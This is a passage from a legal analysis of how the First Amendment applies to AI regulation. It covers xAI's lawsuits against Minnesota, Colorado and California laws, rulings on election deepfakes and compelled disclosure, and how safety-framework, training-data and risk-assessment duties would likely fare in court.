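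The trial judge, Donovan Frank, has not ruled on any of this. On September 4, he denied a preliminary injunction because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He also found that the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

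The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, is stricter than most courts about irreparable harm in speech cases. In *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), it reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm from a First Amendment speech claim. Frank's ruling was consistent with that approach. On September 9, he also refused to block the law during xAI's appeal.

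On October 2, the Eighth Circuit blocked Minnesota's AI nudification ban anyway. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have thought the law was probably unconstitutional, or they may have disagreed with Frank about the delay. When Kosseff wrote on November 4, the court had not decided the appeal.

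### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's 2024 AI act was broader. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide on loans or jobs, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act defined such discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of characteristics such as race or sex, but it exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

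xAI sued on April 9, 2026. It argued that developing a model is an "expressive act," citing *Moody*, and that the act would force it to change Grok's training data and instructions to match Colorado's views on fairness and race, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The company also challenged the act's disclosure duties as compelled speech.

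The argument about expression would be strongest if Colorado had tried to change how Grok answers questions about race. It is much weaker for a system that scores loan applications. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race is discriminating, and using software to produce the score does not make the lender a speaker.

The Justice Department (2026) joined the lawsuit on April 24 with a separate claim under the Equal Protection Clause. It argued that the act pushed companies to consider race and sex to avoid unequal results, while permitting discrimination meant to increase diversity. That claim could succeed even if AI outputs are not speech.

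No court has ruled on either claim. On April 27, a magistrate judge approved an agreement that stopped Colorado from enforcing the act, or any replacement passed in the same session, until after the court ruled on a preliminary injunction, which xAI had not yet requested. On May 14, the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law focuses on notice, recordkeeping and human review of important decisions, as described in Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

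xAI can still challenge the replacement. It has 28 days after the state finishes its implementing rules to ask for an injunction, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no such request by mid-November.

### Election deepfakes and labels

Courts have gone further in cases about election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of candidates and officials. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Christopher Kohls challenged two 2024 California laws. He had made a parody campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Musk's company X also sued.

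One of the laws banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content and exempted satire only if it carried a prominent disclaimer. Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted speech based on its content. He accepted, as the think tank AEI explains, that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but he struck the law down in August 2025 because he found that California had less restrictive options. In an earlier ruling, he had pointed to counter-speech, in which candidates and others expose a fake and answer it.

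The disclaimer had to be as large as the largest other text in the video, and Mendez found that it would fill the screen on Kohls's videos. At that preliminary stage, he left in place a duty to announce that audio-only recordings had been manipulated, so his objection to the video label was partly about its size. A short spoken notice or a small on-screen mark would interfere less with a joke, but it would still be compelled speech, and the Zauderer test does not obviously apply to a political video that sells nothing.

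The second California law required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes that users reported. Mendez struck it down too, but he relied on Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That decision therefore adds little to First Amendment law.

Minnesota has its own election-deepfake law, which applies in the 90 days before an election and remains enforceable for now. In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit refused to block it because a state legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Like Frank's ruling on the nudification ban, the decision did not find the law constitutional.

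### The dangerous-outputs clause in the example statute

The hypothetical statute would require developers to prevent dangerous outputs, such as bioweapon instructions. This requirement is content-based, so a court that considered AI outputs protected speech would probably apply strict scrutiny, unless the instructions fell into an unprotected category.

No category of unprotected speech fits an AI system's weapon instructions well. Incitement covers speech that is meant to cause imminent lawless action and likely to do so, but someone might keep weapon instructions for years before using them. The category of speech integral to a crime fits better. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers. A developer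 that trains its model to refuse requests for weapon instructions has no similar intention.

The government would have a good chance of winning even under strict scrutiny, because few interests are more compelling than preventing an attack that could kill thousands of people. The outcome would then depend on whether the law was drafted narrowly enough to leave room for vaccine research and history. A ban on detailed instructions that give real help beyond ordinary textbooks would meet that test, but a ban on "dangerous biological information" would not. *Holder* supports the narrower version, since the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching specific skills, though only to designated foreign groups.

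The word "prevent" would also cause a problem. No developer can guarantee that nobody will trick its model, so the clause imposes liability without fault, as Minnesota's law does. Congress could reduce this problem by penalizing only developers that knew of a serious weakness or failed to take reasonable precautions.

Congress could instead impose a general duty to take reasonable care that a model does not cause serious harm. Such a law looks content-neutral because it names no subject. It would clearly be valid for harm caused by conduct, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers. But if the harm came from something a reader learned, a jury would have to decide which information was too dangerous to provide. Courts have resisted this for books. In 1991, the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who relied on its mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous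 mushrooms. A vague duty would also encourage developers to make their models refuse harmless questions, much as the ordinance in *Smith* encouraged booksellers to stock fewer books.

The government would have a better case if it combined the two approaches. Congress could require developers to take reasonable care against a short list of catastrophic uses, and judge them by their testing and safeguards rather than penalize them for each bad answer. A judge might still call that law content-based because of the list. But the government could defend it largely as a rule about product design, similar to the design claims that Conway allowed to proceed in *Garcia*. Developers would also know which requests to guard against.

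## Laws that make developers publish information

Philip Zauderer, the Ohio lawyer whose case gave the Zauderer test its name, ran a newspaper advertisement offering to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him, and in 1985 the Supreme Court upheld the reprimand for that omission. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because advertising informs customers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in leaving out a plain fact. Requiring an advertiser to add a sentence also restricts speech less than banning the ad.

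Courts later applied that reasoning to food labels, safety warnings and corporate filings. States that require AI developers to publish information want courts to apply it to their disclosure laws too, but in recent years judges have been less willing to extend it.

### What makes a disclosure controversial

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), pregnancy centers that oppose abortion challenged a California law requiring licensed centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

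Companies have since argued that even a true statement falls outside Zauderer if people disagree about its subject. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has not treated that argument consistently. In 2019, it upheld a Berkeley ordinance requiring shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The danger was disputed, but the court said the ordinance did not make retailers take sides "in a heated political controversy." As Sokhansanj and Arnold point out, courts later blocked cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Berkeley's notice, however, accurately described federal guidelines, whatever the science showed, while the cancer warnings implied a danger that many scientists doubted.

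In 2024, the Ninth Circuit held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that two kinds of report required by California were not commercial speech. The law made large social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The panel reasoned that companies would have to explain their policies using the state's categories, which would reveal their opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics." It said that a platform's existing terms of service, by contrast, might be commercial speech. The panel applied strict scrutiny to the reporting requirements and found that the law would probably fail.

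*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required online services to report on the risks they pose to children. The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny, because companies had to give opinions about which content might harm a child and then reduce the risk. In effect, California was requiring them to judge other people's speech. The panel held that the First Amendment applied even though the reports were confidential.

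X fared worse in New York, where it challenged a law covering nearly the same categories as California's. Judge John Cronan dismissed the case on August 26, 2026 (Stempel, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X*). Cronan applied Zauderer and held that the required information was factual, even though it described decisions involving judgment. He compared it to calorie counts, which are facts even though Burger King chooses to sell higher-calorie food than the salad chain Sweetgreen.

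Cronan had a more favorable precedent than a judge in California would have. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit said that another New York law, on hateful conduct online, would survive under *Zauderer* if it required platforms only to disclose their own policies and give users a way to complain. New York's highest court then read the law narrowly. According to *A Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct Law* (Mann and Polster, 2026), that reading will probably save the law.

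Both federal appeals courts would therefore let a state require a company to publish rules it already has. Cronan's comparison with calories fits such rules well, as it does a count of deleted posts. It fits less well when a company must sort its decisions into categories such as "hate speech," because hate speech, unlike a calorie, has no agreed definition.

### How far Zauderer reaches

The broadest reading of Zauderer covers compelled commercial speech whatever the state's purpose. The Ninth Circuit adopted this reading in the Berkeley case. Other courts have applied Zauderer to country-of-origin labels on meat and to companies' explanations for buying back their shares.

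Some courts instead treat Zauderer as an exception to Central Hudson. A disclosure law outside the exception can still survive if it passes Central Hudson's harder test. Judges sometimes start with Central Hudson to avoid arguing about Zauderer.

The narrowest reading of Zauderer limits it to misleading advertising. Few judges accept this reading, but xAI defends it in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the Supreme Court in a case about drug prices. The company argues that the Court has never applied Zauderer to anything else. It also objects to using Central Hudson for compelled speech, since the Court developed that test for restrictions on speech. In xAI's view, the government can require a company that has chosen to advertise to add a fact, but courts should apply strict scrutiny to an order to speak when the company has said nothing.

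The history partly supports xAI, but xAI's conclusion would be drastic because many ordinary disclosure rules apply to companies that would rather say nothing. In *NIFLA*, the Court expressly declined to question factual disclosures about products. In a brief opposing xAI, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) adds that *Moody* cited *Zauderer* for disclosure duties unrelated to misleading ads. *Moody* offers only modest support, because the justices were telling lower courts what to examine and did not rule on *Zauderer*'s scope.

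The Supreme Court may settle some of these questions in a drug-price case, *PhRMA v. O'Day*. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report how they set prices, treating the reports as commercial speech and applying intermediate scrutiny. xAI warns that the same reasoning would let a state make Hermès explain how it chooses who may buy a Birkin bag. On June 22, the justices asked the federal government for its views, which they do in only about a dozen cases a term (Morgan, *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge*, 2026). The question in the petition is whether intermediate scrutiny is enough whenever a state wants to correct "information asymmetries" about a product (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). A ruling for the manufacturers could undermine California's defense of its AI law.

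### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

That law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI available in California to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. The law applies to models released since 2022. It does not specify how detailed the summary must be. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted fairly general summaries.

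xAI sued in the Central District of California on December 29, 2025, three days before the first summaries were due. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. Judge Bernal denied a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on a legal blog, reproduces much of his reasoning.

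Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. Someone with medical questions, for example, might want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to remove bias and influence Grok's output. Bernal answered that the language about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulates the viewpoints in a model's output.

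The judge then chose Central Hudson over Zauderer. He was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court had rarely used Zauderer outside misleading advertising, and AB 2013 was even further from that setting. This part of his decision is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley case, which binds trial judges in California and which applied Zauderer even though deception was not at issue.

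Under Central Hudson, Bernal rejected xAI's claim that the summaries would be useless to consumers. But he thought later evidence might show that they had little value or that California had demanded more than it needed. He therefore saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but not the likelihood needed for an injunction. The company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

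xAI has a reasonable objection to that last step. California had the burden of justifying its law, so gaps in the evidence should normally count against the state. Bernal counted them largely against xAI.

In its appeal, xAI calls the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). It argues that a training-data summary does not propose a sale and that the company has no economic motive to publish one. It also says Bernal should not have relied on the Oregon case, in which companies reported to an agency instead of posting the information themselves. California replies that facts helping consumers choose a product are "classic commercial speech" (MLex, 2026, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*).

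The argument about motive is weak. Tobacco companies have no economic reason to print health warnings either, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology point out. Their brief compares the summaries to ingredient labels and notes that xAI's lawyers made the same comparison when arguing about trade secrets. The Knight Institute's brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues for a relaxed standard because people need accurate information about AI both as consumers and as citizens. The point about consumers helps California more, since information for citizens sounds less commercial.

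xAI does better with two of the twelve topics. A developer must describe how its datasets further the system's purpose, and why it cleaned or modified them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology see nothing controversial in cleaning data. That is true of removing duplicates, but a developer that filtered out racist or politically slanted text would have to say why, and its answer might resemble the reports in *X Corp.* The court could block those two duties for xAI and leave the other ten in place.

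The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). AB 2013 remains in force while the appeal is pending.

### The climate ruling of November 2026

Nine days before that hearing, a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate disclosure laws. The ruling is preliminary, and the losing side could seek a rehearing or ask the Supreme Court to review it. It is still the closest guide to how the Ninth Circuit would treat AI laws, because the panel considered required disclosures of both plain facts and predictions about risk.

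A Ninth Circuit panel allowed California to require large companies, under SB 253, to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that these reports are commercial speech because they give investors facts about a business. The panel applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* was the right test. It credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

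The panel applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that companies report emissions by their suppliers and customers, and the requirement probably fails that test. Companies do not control those emissions and would often have to estimate them, and the panel thought the figures were not relevant enough to investors' decisions.

The second law, on climate-related financial risks, also received strict scrutiny and probably fails entirely. Companies would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should affect their strategy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the panel considered these to be value-laden judgments on a political subject. The panel also said that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary reports or regulating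 emissions directly.

*Sanchez* helps California defend AB 2013. Developers know what data they used, so a training-data summary is more like a company's report of its own emissions than an estimate of its suppliers' emissions. But California also had studies supporting its emissions law, and it will need evidence that the summaries are useful to someone.

### Safety frameworks, risk assessments, incident reports and audits

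Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice to legislators, published five months before *Sanchez*, fits the ruling well. They recommend asking for facts instead of judgments, tying each disclosure to a product and how people develop or use it, and not making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. They also notice that judges seem more comfortable with disclosures about how a product works than with those that make a company suggest its product is harmful, though this is a pattern in the cases and not a formal rule.

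Three state laws on the most powerful models require both kinds. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. No one appears to have filed a First Amendment challenge to any of them so far. xAI published a safety framework on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. But Sokhansanj warns that xAI's arguments in that case, if accepted, would also threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

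SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The duty to follow the framework regulates conduct, while the duty to publish it compels speech. Much of the published content describes what a company does, such as which tests it runs, who approves a release and how it protects its model weights. A court could treat that as commercial speech under the comments on existing policies in *X Corp.* A developer might object that the state chose the topics, but cybersecurity and internal approvals are much less political than hate speech, and the developer sets its own thresholds for unacceptable risk.

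Risk assessments are the most vulnerable part of these laws. SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new frontier model. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's help with a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people. A developer that estimates the chance of such an attack is making a prediction, not stating a fact as it does when it reports test results, and the Ninth Circuit was hostile to compelled predictions in *Sanchez* and *NetChoice*.

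California could distinguish both cases. An AI developer would be assessing its own product, whereas the climate law required companies to say how the world might affect their profits. The assessments also do not require a developer to decide which lawful posts are bad for children. If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, the state would have a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but narrow tailoring would be harder to show. A developer could follow *Sanchez* and argue that California should regulate dangerous models directly instead of making companies write about them. California could answer that it cannot write sensible safety rules until it knows what developers are finding.

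Incident reports are easier to defend. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Such a report mostly describes what happened, like an airline's accident report. After *NetChoice*, a state cannot assume that confidentiality removes the First Amendment issue. A confidential report also may not be commercial speech, because it does not help customers choose a product. But the Supreme Court has treated filing with the government as less intrusive than speaking to the public. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money reached charity, but suggested that the state could publish the fundraisers' financial filings itself.

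Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Letting an auditor inspect records and test safeguards is conduct, so that duty should get rational-basis review. A duty to publish the auditor's conclusions would raise a different issue, because the developer would have to distribute someone else's opinion of its product. A state could reduce this problem by having the auditor report to a regulator, or by requiring the developer to disclose only that an audit took place and what it covered.

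### The publication clause in the example statute

The hypothetical statute's requirement to publish a training-data summary would probably survive First Amendment review. A court would probably apply *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*, and Congress could meet either test if it limited the summary to information that users can use. Congress should leave out open-ended questions about why a developer filtered its data.

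A court could uphold or strike down the safety framework requirement, because the clause does not specify what the framework must contain. If Congress asked for the developer's procedures, the tests it ran and the results, the requirement would be about as likely to survive as the summary requirement. If Congress also asked how likely a catastrophe is, or what level of risk society should accept, a court following *Sanchez* would probably apply strict scrutiny to those questions. The government could still justify the question about likelihood by showing that it needs developers' estimates to prevent mass deaths. It would struggle to justify the question about acceptable risk, because the answer is a company's opinion on public policy.

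Congress could require developers to send their predictions confidentially to a federal agency and publish only the facts. It should also state that the duties are severable, meaning that a court can strike down one and keep the rest. California left this unclear, and the Ninth Circuit sent *Sanchez* back for the trial judge to decide whether the supplier-emissions duty is severable. If it is not, California could lose the reports that the panel allowed.
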